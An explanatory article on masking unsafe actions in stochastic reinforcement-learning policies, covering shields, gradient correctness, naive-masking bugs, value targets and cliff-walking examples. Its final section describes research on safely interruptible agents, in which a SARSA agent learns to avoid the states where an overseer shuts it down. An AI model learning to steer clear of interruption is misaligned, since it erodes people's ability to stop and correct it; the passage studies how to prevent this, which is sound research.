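# Setting the probability of unsafe actions to zero in a stochastic policy: effects on behaviour, exploration and learning

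## Stochastic policies, unsafe actions and the ways of ruling them out

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Many agents follow a stochastic policy, a rule that gives each action a probability in each state, and choose actions by sampling from it. Sampling lets the agent explore, but if it visits a state often enough, it will eventually take every action that has a probability above zero there, including harmful ones. One remedy, called action masking, is to set the probability of every unsafe action to exactly zero and redistribute that probability among the permitted actions. Masking affects learning as well as behaviour, because the agent gathers no experience of actions it never takes.

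### A grid world with a cliff

An agent can move up, down, left or right on a grid four cells wide and three high. It starts in the bottom left corner, the goal is the bottom right corner, and the two cells between them are a cliff. Each move subtracts 1 from the agent's total reward, and reaching the goal adds 10. Falling off the cliff ends the episode, which is one run from start to finish.

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the standard form of such a problem, the Markov decision process. It has states (here the cells), actions, a transition function p(s′|s,a) for the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from a given moment on:

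G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 1, the shortest safe route (up, right three times, down) has a return of 10 − 5 = 5.

There are two value functions. V(s) is the expected return from state s under the current policy, and Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and following the policy afterwards. Suppose C is the cell directly above the left half of the cliff, and the agent takes the shortest route after its first move. Q(C, right) is then 7, which is the prize minus 1 for each of three moves. Q(C, down) is −1, because the move gives −1 and no reward follows.

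A neural network that represents a stochastic policy puts out a logit for each action, an unnormalised score z, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

Suppose the logits in C are 0 for up, 1 for down, 0 for left and 2 for right. Softmax then gives probabilities of about 8, 22, 8 and 61 per cent. The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so softmax alone never produces a zero. Even if training reduced the probability of "down" to one in ten thousand, the agent would still fall about a hundred times in a million visits to C. A mask removes "down" from the sum, and renormalisation gives about 11 per cent each for up and left and 79 per cent for right. This reduces the policy's support, the set of actions with more than zero probability, from four actions to three.

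Agents learn in two main ways. Policy-gradient methods adjust the network's weights directly, raising the log-probability of each sampled action in proportion to the return that followed it. Q-learning instead estimates Q, moving Q(s,a) after each step towards r + γ max Q(s′,a′), where the maximum is over actions in the next state. The agent then usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally takes a random one to explore.

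Basic policy-gradient methods are on-policy, meaning they need data from the current policy. Q-learning is off-policy, so it can use actions from any source, including human demonstrations. This difference matters when a safety component changes the agent's action before it reaches the environment.

### Invalid actions and unsafe actions

Much of what researchers know about masks comes from games, where masks hide invalid actions, which the rules or the environment do not allow. In the start cell of the grid, for example, "left" is invalid because it runs into the outer wall. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives the example of Dota 2, whose full list of actions has 1,837,080 entries. Most of them are impossible at any given moment. A player cannot buy an item without enough gold, for instance.

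Moving down from C is different because the environment will carry it out. An unsafe action is one that the agent can execute but that leads, immediately or unavoidably later, to a forbidden outcome. Such an action may still earn a high return. If there is a coin worth 20 at the foot of the cliff, Q(C, down) is 19, compared with 7 for the safe route, so an agent that maximises reward should jump, and more training will make it jump more reliably.

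The difference between illegal and unsafe actions affects which results can be applied to unsafe ones. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) count an action as valid only if it is both applicable and safe, so walking into lava is invalid. Their main theorem assumes that in every visited state, each invalid action has a lower Q-value than the best valid one, by some margin. This is nearly true by definition for illegal moves. For unsafe actions, it holds only where the reward already reflects the harm, so it fails in the coin example.

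Huang and Ontañón's proof that training under a mask still follows a correct policy gradient does not need this assumption. It treats the mask as a fixed function of the state, whatever the reason for masking, so it also applies to masks on unsafe actions. Masking illegal moves speeds up learning without lowering the highest return the agent can reach, but masking unsafe actions may lower it.

Unsafe actions are also harder to recognise than illegal moves, because safety depends on what can happen next and not just on the present position. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call an action safe only if the agent can stay out of unsafe states from then on, whatever the environment does. Their example is a delivery drone flying between buildings in a gusty wind. To find the states from which the drone cannot be sure of avoiding a crash, they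 start with the crash states and add every state in which, whatever the drone does, the wind could push it into a state already in the set. They repeat this until the set stops growing. In the drone's grid, the procedure marks cells up to three steps from a collision.

The same happens on the cliff if C is icy and any move from it may end in a slide. Forbidding "down" in C is then useless, so the mask has to forbid stepping onto C. A state's safe action set contains the actions after which the agent can still avoid every forbidden outcome forever. A safety mask has to be built from this set rather than from a list of obviously bad moves.

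### Five ways of dealing with an unsafe action

Koenighofer and colleagues sort safe reinforcement learning methods into those that change the reward, those that add a separate cost, and those that block actions. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) divides the blocking methods further into masking, replacement and projection.

| Option | Can the policy propose the unsafe action? | Can the agent execute it? | What the learner receives |
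|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | No | No | Permitted actions and their real consequences; nothing about the others |
| Action replacement | Yes | No | The outcome of a substitute, filed under the proposal, the substitute or both |
| Action projection | Yes | No | The outcome of the nearest safe action, the same for many different proposals |
| Reward penalty | Yes | Yes | The real outcome, with a lower reward |
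| Limit on expected cost | Yes | Yes, but a policy that meets the limit does so rarely | The real outcome, the full reward and a separate cost |

Under replacement, the policy can propose any action, and a safety component swaps unsafe proposals for safe ones. Krasowski and colleagues found two kinds of substitute in the literature: a random draw from the safe actions, and a fixed fallback such as braking. The choice of substitute alters behaviour. With the logits given for C and "up" as the fallback, the agent goes up about 31 per cent of the time, though its network gives "up" a probability of only 8 per cent. A random draw yields roughly 16, 16 and 69 per cent for up, left and right, a flatter distribution than the 11, 11 and 79 per cent under a mask.

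If the policy proposes "down" but a replacement sends the agent up, the reward could be credited to either the proposed action or the executed one. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend the executed action. Krasowski and colleagues expect that to suit off-policy methods, but favour the proposed action for on-policy ones because an on-policy update assumes that the action came from the current policy. Their distinction seems sounder, given how the policy gradient works. Another option is to record the proposed action and subtract a penalty from the reward when it needed correction. With a discrete mask, this problem does not arise because the chosen action and the executed action are the same.

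Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, so it suits continuous ones, such as a steering angle or a motor force. On the grid, up, left and right have no meaningful distance from down. Suppose that 30 degrees is the sharpest safe turn. Proposals of 40 and 90 degrees both become 30 and earn the same reward, so the learner cannot tell which was closer to being safe. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing and show that its form depends on where the designer puts the projection. If the projection is part of the environment, the agent has to learn from experience that the two proposals have equal value. If it is the last layer of the policy, it removes from the gradient the component that would have moved the proposal back towards the safe set. Designers often respond by adding a penalty proportional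 to the size of the correction.

Penalties and limits on expected cost leave the agent able to take the unsafe action. A penalty is a soft constraint because the agent can trade it against other rewards. With a penalty of 5 for a fall, jumping for the coin is still worth 14, twice as much as the safe route. A limit on expected cost counts harm separately from reward. The agent maximises its return while keeping average harm below a limit, say 0.01 falls per episode, so a policy that falls once in a hundred episodes complies. Neither approach needs a model of the environment, which Krasowski and colleagues regard as the main advantage of such soft constraints. However, the agent has to experience falls to learn about them, especially early in training.

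### Where a mask comes from

The easiest source is a rulebook. A game engine already knows which moves are legal and can hand over the list at every step.

The best-developed way to identify unsafe actions is a shield, a component that determines which actions the agent may execute, usually from a model of the environment. A "post-shield" replaces an unsafe action after the agent chooses it, while a "pre-shield" masks unsafe actions before the agent chooses. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) computes the mask from the risk of each action in each state. An action's risk is the probability of eventually reaching a forbidden state if the agent takes that action and from then on acts as safely as possible. The mask permits actions whose risk is at or below a threshold δ, or the least risky ones if no action qualifies.

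A zero in such a mask therefore rules out an action, but the unsafe outcome may still occur. With δ = 0.05, the agent may take a small risk at each step. Koenighofer and colleagues construct a case in which every choice passes the threshold but the policy as a whole exceeds the risk the designer meant to allow. The guarantee is absolute only if the threshold is zero, the model is correct and the starting state is safe. Verifiers tend to err on the side of caution. In the scheme of Krasowski and colleagues, a verifier may reject a safe action but never accepts an unsafe one.

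Some prohibitions depend on what happened earlier. In *Pure-Past Action Masking*, Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024) give each action a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. The action is available only while its formula is true of the history so far. For instance, an agent controlling a water tank may open the valve only if the valve is closed now and was closed one step earlier. They prove that such formulas can express every safety constraint that a shield can.

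When nobody can write the rule in terms of what the agent observes, a classifier can learn it. Zabounidis and colleagues train the agent with a true mask while also training the network to predict valid actions from the agent's observations. At deployment, the predicted mask replaces the true one. It did almost as well as the true mask in their tests, scoring 43.2 against 43.9. But a classifier's mistakes can rule out a necessary action while leaving a dangerous one available.

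All of these methods depend on human judgement, because someone has to decide what is forbidden. In one of Varricchione and colleagues' test environments, the agent serves drinks and may not give alcohol to minors, a rule that a model of the physical world would not supply. Krasowski and colleagues mention a more direct role for people, whose feedback could supply the fallback action.

The idea has several sources. Krasowski and colleagues trace the discussion of risk in reinforcement learning back at least to Heger's work of 1994, and in 2015 García and Fernández divided the field into methods that change what the agent optimises and methods that change how it explores. Masks were developed separately, as a practical device in game agents, including those for StarCraft II in 2017 and Dota 2 in 2019. Huang and Ontañón found that reports on these systems usually described the mask in only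 a few sentences, and in 2020 they supplied the missing theory for policy gradients. Shields came from the verification of reactive systems, programs that respond continuously to their surroundings, and reached reinforcement learning in 2018. In the version by Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent ranked its preferred actions and the shield executed the highest-ranked safe one. Fulton and Platzer independently developed a similar scheme using a theorem prover. Pranger and Könighofer wrote in June 2026 that shielding still had few applications in reinforcement learning, which they blamed largely on a lack of tools, and they released a library that passes a computed mask to standard training software.

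### Proofs, experiments and observations

A proof covers every run, including those nobody has tried. Krasowski and colleagues show by induction that an agent that starts in a provably safe state always has another safe action available. However, such a guarantee depends on its premises being true. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that if the model wrongly lists a state as harmless, the shield will not keep the agent away from it. A proof about a mask also cannot establish how fast a particular network will learn under it.

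Attributing a difference in speed or reward to the mask requires controlled experiments that run the same task and algorithm with and without it, over several random seeds. So far, most of these experiments have used small environments. Koenighofer and colleagues averaged five runs on a drone grid, and Huang and Ontañón used four random seeds on maps of at most 24 by 24 cells.

Large game-playing agents trained for months under a mask show that masks are compatible with strong play at that scale. There is rarely a comparable agent trained without the mask, so the mask's contribution to the agent's skill is unknown. These masks also encoded the rules of a game, so the agents' success provides little evidence about the effects of forbidding an action that would have earned reward.

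## Theory: the action probabilities and the policy gradient under a mask

Let m(s,a) be 1 if the mask permits action a in state s, and 0 if it does not. The masked policy is the softmax with m written into it:

π_m(a|s) = m(s,a) exp(z_a) / Σ_b m(s,b) exp(z_b)

If P is the total probability that the unmasked policy π gives to the permitted actions in a state, masking changes the probability of each permitted action a from π(a|s) to π(a|s)/P. In cell C of the cliff grid, P is about 0.78, so every permitted probability grows by a factor of 1.29. The ratios between permitted actions don't change, so the agent is still about 7.4 times as likely to go right as up. The freed probability is shared in proportion to the permitted actions' original probabilities, regardless of how closely each action resembles the forbidden one. If only one permitted action remains, the agent takes it with certainty,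 even if its unmasked probability was 0.001.

In *Generative Modelling of Stochastic Actions with Arbitrary Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Karunasena and colleagues (2023) obtain the same policy by rejection sampling. The agent draws actions from π until one is valid. This avoids checking every action in a very long list, but it takes 1/P draws on average, which is slow when few actions are valid.

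KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it is zero when they are identical. The divergence of the masked policy π_m from the unmasked policy π is log(1/P), as *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) notes for masks on language models. In C it is 0.25. For any other policy q that uses only permitted actions, the divergence of q from π is log(1/P) plus the divergence of q from π_m. Renormalisation is therefore the smallest change, by this measure, that removes the unsafe action.

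In code, the designer overwrites the logits of forbidden actions before the softmax. Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, set them to minus infinity. Huang and Ontañón used −100,000,000 and called the resulting probability "virtually zero". In single-precision arithmetic it is exactly zero, because exp(x) rounds to zero once x is below about −104. If the forbidden logit were set to only −10 and three permitted logits were 1, the forbidden action would keep a probability of about 6 in a million, and the agent would almost certainly take it at least once in a million visits to that state.

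The choice between the two conventions matters when a mask forbids every action. Stappert and colleagues combine two masks by permitting only the actions that both permit, which can leave none even when each safety rule is sensible. If every logit is set to minus infinity, the softmax returns an undefined value, which usually stops the program. Setting them all to −100,000,000 instead makes them equal, so the agent picks a forbidden action at random and the program reports no error. A safety mask needs an explicit check for this case.

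### The masked update is a true gradient

The policy gradient theorem applies to any policy whose probabilities are differentiable functions of the network's weights θ:

∇J = E[ Σ_t G_t ∇ log π(a_t|s_t) ]

Here J is the expected return, G_t is the return from step t on, and the actions are sampled from the same policy π that appears inside the logarithm. Huang and Ontañón prove that the masked policy π_m is differentiable, as the theorem requires. In each state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, as are the network and the softmax, so their composition π_m is differentiable too. The theorem therefore holds with π_m in place of π, and the update follows the gradient of the expected return that the agent earns with the mask on.

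The proof also covers the masks that Stappert and colleagues use to impose rules of thumb from human experts. It requires that the mask not depend on the weights θ. It therefore doesn't cover a rule such as "keep the three actions with the highest logits", because a small change in the weights can abruptly change which actions the rule keeps.

For a sampled action a, the gradient of log π_m(a|s) with respect to a permitted logit z_i is 1 − π_m(i|s) if i = a and −π_m(i|s) otherwise. The gradient with respect to a forbidden logit is zero, because π_m does not depend on that logit.

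Huang and Ontañón illustrate this with a single decision among four actions, each with a logit of 1 and a reward of +1. Suppose the agent samples the first action:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without a mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gradient without a mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Probability with action 3 masked | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
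| Gradient with action 3 masked | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

The zero in the last row is useful for learning because it removes updates that can make the agent less likely to choose actions it will need later. Zabounidis and colleagues show how this happens without a mask. Each time a network lowers the logit of "descend" in a corridor without stairs, the shared weights also lower it at the staircase, which the agent has not yet reached. Under their assumptions, the probability of "descend" at the staircase is at most e^(−K)/n, where n is the number of actions and K grows with every such update. A bonus for randomness keeps this probability above a minimum but does not prevent the decline.

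Setting the probability to zero also means that training does not teach the network to avoid the forbidden action, so the agent's safety depends almost entirely on the mask. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) points out that a permitted action with bad results loses probability, while a masked one receives no gradient. Suppose training lowers the logit of a poor but permitted action from 1 to −3, while the masked action's logit stays at 1. Without the mask, the agent would then be about 55 times as likely to take the forbidden action as the poor one.

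### Sampling with the mask and differentiating without it

An easy mistake is to sample actions from π_m, so that the agent never takes a forbidden one, but compute log π(a|s) from the original logits in the learning code. Huang and Ontañón call this naive masking.

In the four-action example, every action earns the same reward, so the expected gradient should be zero. The agent samples each permitted action a third of the time. With the correct formula, the gradient for each permitted logit is therefore 2/3 with probability 1/3 and −1/3 with probability 2/3, which averages to zero. Under naive masking, the gradient for each permitted logit is 3/4 with probability 1/3 and −1/4 with probability 2/3, which averages to +1/12, and the gradient for the masked logit is always −1/4.

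For a constant reward c, the expected naive update is c(π_m − π). Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, call this component drift and separate it from the signal, the part of the update that depends on which action led to which reward. Drift moves the network towards the sampling policy when the average reward is positive and away from it when the average is negative.

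The pull lowers the logit of the unsafe action in this example, but its direction depends on the sign of the reward. A constant reward of −1 would change the figures to −1/12 and +1/4, and the network would raise the logit of an action that the agent never tried. A designer who wants the network itself to learn to avoid the unsafe action would do better to add a separate training term whose sign does not depend on the reward.

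Drift also changes behaviour while the mask is still on. In cell C, a reward of +1 for every action produces an expected naive update of +0.18 for right, +0.02 each for up and left, and −0.22 for down. The gap between right and the other two widens even though every action earns the same reward. With negative rewards, it narrows. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, prove a related result about the randomness of the unmasked policy. It covers samplers that consistently favour either the more probable actions, for instance by keeping only the most probable ones, or the less probable actions. The mask in C does neither, because it removes the second most probable action and keeps both more and less probable ones. Their sign law therefore does not apply to safety masks in general.

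Most policy-gradient agents compute the advantage by subtracting an estimate of V(s) from the return. If the estimate were exact for the masked policy, the advantages would average to zero in each state and the drift would vanish in expectation. This may be why Huang and Ontañón's naive agents still learned their task, though their policies changed far more sharply between updates. Real estimates are inexact, so some drift can remain. Marek and Ryabinin explain that centring the rewards over a batch does not have the same effect as subtracting V(s), because some states in the batch have higher expected returns than others.

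Chen and colleagues derive the correction by differentiating the renormalised policy directly. Since log π_m(a|s) = log π(a|s) − log P, the right gradient is

∇ log π_m(a|s) = ∇ log π(a|s) − ∇P / P

Naive masking leaves the term ∇P/P out of the gradient. When Chen and colleagues omitted it from their own algorithm, the number of valid actions among the agent's draws fell rapidly, and the program risked crashing because it might draw no valid actions. In the four-action example, ∇P/P is (1/12, 1/12, −1/4, 1/12), which is exactly the drift. Subtracting it from the unmasked gradient (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25) gives the masked gradient in the table, (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33).

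Importance sampling, the usual remedy when one policy gathers the data and another learns from it, does not remove the drift here. It weights each sample by the ratio of the learner's probability to the sampler's. Marek and Ryabinin write that this cancels drift exactly, which is true if the sampler can produce every action that the learner can. Under a mask the ratio is P for every permitted action, so the weighting only multiplies the drift by P, as Wang and colleagues show. In the example, +1/12 and −1/4 become +1/16 and −3/16. No other positive weights would work either, because every sample moves the forbidden logit in the same direction, and the forbidden action, the only one that would move it back, never occurs in the data.

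Wang and colleagues measured the effect on language models that learned from samples restricted to the most likely words. Over ten training steps, the score on held-out mathematics problems fell from 78.7 to 75.3 per cent with a mismatched learner and rose to 84.2 per cent with a renormalised one. Some of that rise may be recovery, because both runs started from a model already trained with the mismatch.

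### Entropy, divergence and probability ratios

The log-probability is not the only quantity in the training code that depends on the policy. Three others need the same mask.

Many agents receive an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping their choices random. Entropy is −Σ π log π, and for a masked agent the sum should use the masked probabilities, with forbidden actions contributing zero. If the code uses the unmasked probabilities in C, the bonus raises the logit of "down", because spreading probability over four actions gives more entropy than spreading it over three. The maximum entropy also varies between states. It is log 3, about 1.1, with three permitted actions and zero with one, so an algorithm that adjusts the bonus to hold entropy at 1.2 would keep increasing the bonus in C without reaching the target. Zero times minus infinity is undefined on a computer, so a logit of minus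 infinity can break the entropy calculation. Using −100,000,000 instead avoids this problem.

KL terms keep the new policy close to an old one or to a fixed reference. In the four-action example, if the old policy is masked and the new one is not, the KL divergence from old to new is log(4/3), or about 0.29, before any learning has taken place. A program that ends an update when the divergence passes 0.02 would stop immediately. If instead the old policy is unmasked and the new one is masked, the divergence is infinite, because the new policy gives zero probability to an action that the old one can take.

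Probability ratios matter most in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that Huang and Ontañón used. PPO makes several updates from each batch of experience. To allow for changes in the policy since the agent collected the batch, it multiplies each advantage by r = π_new(a|s)/π_old(a|s). It also passes on no gradient for changes that would move r further outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose the old probability is masked (1/3) and the new one is not (1/4). Then r is 0.75 before the first update, already below the range. An action with a negative advantage gets no gradient, because its probability appears to have fallen far enough already, so the agent would at first learn only from actions with positive advantages. When Wang and colleagues made four clipped updates per batch instead of one, the effect of their mismatch grew sevenfold.

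The remedy is to store each mask with the experience it produced and apply it to both policies. DeepSeek (2025) does this for its language model V3.2, reusing the sampler's list of permitted tokens (pieces of text) during training. *Stale but Stable* (2026) describes the same fix but avoids the problem by sampling from all tokens, which a safety mask doesn't allow. Recomputing the mask later is riskier, because if the mask comes from a classifier that is still being trained, it may have changed.

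### Zero and nearly zero

If an agent has a probability ε of an unsafe action at each step, independently of earlier steps, its chance of at least one in T steps is

1 − (1 − ε)^T

With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the chance of at least one unsafe action is 63 per cent. Reducing ε to 0.0001 lowers it to about 10 per cent, but over 10,000 steps it is again 63 per cent. To keep the chance below 1 per cent over a million steps, ε has to be about one in a hundred million. If ε is exactly zero, the chance is zero for any T.

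Learning from reward alone approaches such low probabilities very slowly. The expected update to an action's logit is its probability times its advantage, so the update for an unsafe action shrinks as the action becomes rare. In a choice between one safe and one unsafe action with fixed rewards, the unsafe probability falls roughly in inverse proportion to the amount of training. Reaching one in ten thousand takes about ten times as much training as reaching one in a thousand, and reaching one in a hundred million takes about 100,000 times as much.

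The next update to the weights or an unfamiliar state can also raise a small probability again. A mask keeps the probability at zero for any weights, but only if the list of forbidden actions is complete. If gaps in the list let through an unsafe action once in a thousand steps on average, the chance of at least one over 1,000 steps is again 63 per cent.

### Safe steps and safe runs

Suppose an agent's unmasked policy chooses between A and B with equal probability. Every continuation after B is safe, but after A the policy would choose an unsafe continuation 90 per cent of the time. A still has a safe continuation, so it does not count as unsafe and the mask leaves its probability at 50 per cent. The mask removes the unsafe continuations only after the agent has chosen A, and rescales the probabilities of the safe ones.

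Conditioning on safety gives a different answer. If the unmasked agent runs 100 times, about 50 runs go through A, of which 5 are safe, and the other 50 go through B, all of them safe. Discarding the unsafe runs leaves 55, of which 5, or 9 per cent, went through A.

Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, give the general formula for language models whose output has to follow a grammar. In the notation used here it is

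π*(a|s) = π(a|s) Φ(s,a) / Σ_b π(b|s) Φ(s,b)

where Φ(s,a) is the probability that the unmasked policy, having taken action a, stays within the rules to the end. Mathematicians call this reweighting a Doob transform. Masking amounts to replacing Φ with 1 for every permitted action, and Nie and colleagues prove that the two policies agree only if Φ is the same for all of them. In the example it is 0.1 for A and 1 for B.

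Masking and conditioning can give very different probabilities even in small problems. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) considers 32 equally likely strings of five binary digits, of which 17 are grammatical. Conditioning on grammaticality gives each grammatical string a probability of 1/17, but masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, because half of all runs begin with 0 and the mask then forces every later digit to be 0.

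A mask that accounts for later steps narrows the gap but does not close it. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) describes a mask that removes every token from which no valid text can follow in the remaining space, much as a safe action set excludes actions with no safe continuation. Such a mask removes only options for which Φ is zero, so an option for which Φ is 0.1 keeps its full weight.

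The same thing can happen within a single action that has several parts. If a network places emergency vehicles one at a time and must keep them close together, it may choose a good place for the first that leaves only bad places for the others. Chen and colleagues suspect this is why such a network did poorly in their tests.

With a perfect mask, both agents at the junction are safe if the danger lies in their own later choices. However, the masked agent depends more on the mask. If the mask after A fails in one run in a hundred, the masked agent, which goes to A half the time, does something unsafe in about 0.45 per cent of runs, compared with about 0.08 per cent for the other agent, which goes there 9 per cent of the time.

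If the danger comes from the environment, conditioning on survival is a worse way to choose actions than masking. Suppose that after A, a gust of wind causes a crash 90 per cent of the time whatever the agent does. Runs through A then survive only when there is no such gust, which the agent cannot control. If the agent matches the action proportions among all surviving runs and chooses A 9 per cent of the time, it will crash in about 8 per cent of all runs. A mask built from the safe action set forbids A outright. Language models do not face this problem when they write text, because they choose every token themselves, so results about grammars only partly transfer to physical agents.

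Training may change both the 50 and the 9 per cent figures. The masked gradient favours whichever of A and B gives the higher expected return when the mask continues to apply afterwards. If the one safe path beyond A has a high return, the agent will learn to choose A almost every time, although its unmasked policy would usually do something unsafe there.

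## Theory: what the value function learns when actions are removed

Most agents estimate values as well as choosing actions, and a mask changes what those values ought to be. Without a mask, the highest achievable Q-values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, in which the value of an action is its reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. With a mask, the maximum covers permitted actions only:

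Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′), with the maximum over the a′ permitted in s′

When unsafe actions are removed, V(s) is the highest Q(s,a) among the permitted actions in s. If γ is below 1, rewards are bounded and every state has at least one permitted action, the resulting Bellman equation has exactly one solution. Applying the Bellman update to any two sets of value estimates shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its previous size, so repeated updates converge to the same values from any starting point. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026) note in *Confessions of a Masked MDP* that when the mask is known in advance, learning is statistically the same as in an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem.

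The solution Q(s,a) is now the return from taking a and then acting as well as possible with the mask on at every later step. On the cliff grid with the coin, V(C) is 19 without a mask and 7 with one. The coin doesn't affect the masked value, because the masked agent can never collect it. Removing actions cannot increase a maximum, so no state has a higher value under the best masked policy than under the best unmasked one.

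### The mask belongs in the learning target

A designer who applies the mask when the agent chooses an action can easily forget to apply it when taking the maximum in the Q-learning target, r + γ max Q(s′,a′).

Suppose a move earns no reward and leads to a state where the best permitted action is worth 1, but a masked action still has its random initial value of 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target for the move should be 0.9, but it is 4.5 if the mask is not applied when calculating it. One step earlier, the estimate becomes 4.05 instead of 0.81, and the error continues to spread back along the route. Q-learning usually corrects overestimates because the agent tries the overvalued action and gets a lower return than estimated. Here the mask prevents the agent from trying the action, so it learns to head for states that contain an overvalued forbidden action.

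The error can only make the target too high. Had the initial value been 0, the maximum would have picked the permitted action and the target would have been correct. But starting every estimate at zero doesn't always prevent the error. In a task where each move gives a reward of −1 and there is no positive reward, all true values are negative, so the maximum picks a removed action whose estimate is still zero.

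*Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Industrial Assembly Lines* (2025) avoids the problem by setting the Q-values of infeasible actions to minus infinity in the training loss as well as when the agent chooses actions. It also applies the mask when the agent explores at random.

Leaving the mask out of the target does harm even if the forbidden action's value is accurate. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two branches. The upper branch leads to either an unsafe path worth 3 or a safe one worth 1, and the lower branch is safe and worth 2. An agent trained without a mask learns, correctly, that the upper branch can yield 3. If the designer then applies a mask only when the agent selects actions, the agent takes the upper branch, where the unsafe path is unavailable, and gets 1. With the mask in the target,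 the upper branch's value falls to 1 during training, so the agent takes the lower branch and gets 2.

Something similar probably happened in their highway simulator. The agent that applied the mask only when choosing actions never changed lanes in any training run, while the agent with the mask in its target drove fast and followed every rule. The second method can also learn from people whose actions were not masked, because the target excludes forbidden actions no matter who took them. Kalweit and colleagues trained one such agent on about 20,000 recorded steps of human driving on German motorways.

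Some masks vary between visits to the same state, for instance because they depend on traffic that the state does not record. *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets* (Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) handles this by taking the highest action value in each set of actions that might be available, then averaging over the sets. In one example, an agent can stay where it is and receive a reward of 0.5 a step, or receive 0.5 for moving to a second state and then come back. The return trip gives a reward of 1 if a certain action is available and 0 otherwise. An agent that assumes the action is always available chooses to go back and forth because it expects an average of 0.75 a step. If the action is available only a fifth of the time, the agent averages 0.35 and would have done better to stay.

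### The edge of the cliff, with and without a mask

SARSA (state, action, reward, state, action) is similar to Q-learning, but it moves Q(s,a) towards r + γQ(s′,a′), where a′ is the action the agent takes next, including any random exploratory move. Under a mask, a′ is always a permitted action, so the target needs no change. The V estimates in most policy-gradient agents need no change either, because they average the returns that the masked agent earned.

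Because SARSA is on-policy, its values include the penalties that result from the agent's own exploration. Drake University's *RL q learning* gives the standard example, in which an agent walks near a cliff. Each move carries a penalty of 1, and a fall carries a penalty of 100 and returns the agent to the start. The agent moves at random 10 per cent of the time. Q-learning learns the shortest route, which runs along the edge, so a random move occasionally sends the agent over. SARSA learns a longer, safer route.

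Suppose this cliff is ten cells long. At each edge cell, the agent has a 10 per cent chance of moving at random and then a one in four chance of moving down, which makes 2.5 per cent. Over ten steps its chance of falling is

1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 22 per cent

Each fall loses 100 points, so walking along the edge loses about 22 points on average in the first attempt alone. Walking one row higher adds only two moves, so SARSA learns to avoid the edge.

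If a mask forbids "down" along the edge, random moves can no longer cause a fall. The detour then only wastes two moves, so SARSA learns the same route as Q-learning. Its estimates for the edge cells rise above those for the cells one row further from the cliff. This ranking is correct for an agent that will always have the mask, because the edge is safe for that agent.

If the mask is removed, an agent that keeps its route and its 10 per cent of random moves falls in about 22 per cent of crossings. An agent that learned by falling walks one row higher, so it has to make two bad moves in succession to fall. If it steps straight back up after the first, its chance of falling is about 0.6 per cent, which makes the agent trained with the mask more than thirty times as likely to fall.

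Turning off exploration when the mask is removed may not prevent falls, because the Q-value of "down" at the edge was never updated during training. Every trained value in this version of the task is negative, so if the table of estimates started at zero, "down" has the highest value in the first edge cell. The agent therefore chooses it and steps off. Each fall then corrects the estimate for only one cell.

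A designer who expects to remove the mask later could train the forbidden actions' Q-values towards a fixed low number, such as −100, without ever executing those actions. This does not affect the other Q-values if the maximum in the Q-learning update excludes the forbidden actions, although in a neural network the extra training could still distort them.

### Learning from overridden actions

An overseer who intervenes only some of the time poses a different problem, because the agent gathers experience both with and without the intervention. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or fetch boxes from outside for a reward of 1. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. If the robot learns from these interruptions, it stays indoors, although the owners would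 prefer it to fetch boxes. Orseau and Armstrong call a learning algorithm safely interruptible if it eventually behaves in the way that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

An example with two states and a discount factor of 0.5 shows that Q-learning and SARSA differ. In the first state, action b earns 0.9 and leaves the agent where it is, while action a earns 1 and leads to the second state. There, a earns 1 again, but an overseer may force the agent to take an action that earns nothing.

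| Behaviour | Value from the first state |
|---|---|
| Always a, with no interruptions | 2 |
| Always b | 1.8 |
| Always a, interrupted at least half the time | At most 1.75 |

SARSA learns from the next action taken, so it comes to prefer b and avoids the overseer. Q-learning prefers a, because its target uses the best next action even when the overseer forced a different one. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) explains that the policy the agent follows does not appear in the Q-learning update and enters SARSA's only through the next action. Orseau and Armstrong repair SARSA by drawing that next action from the agent's own policy instead of using the one the overseer imposed.

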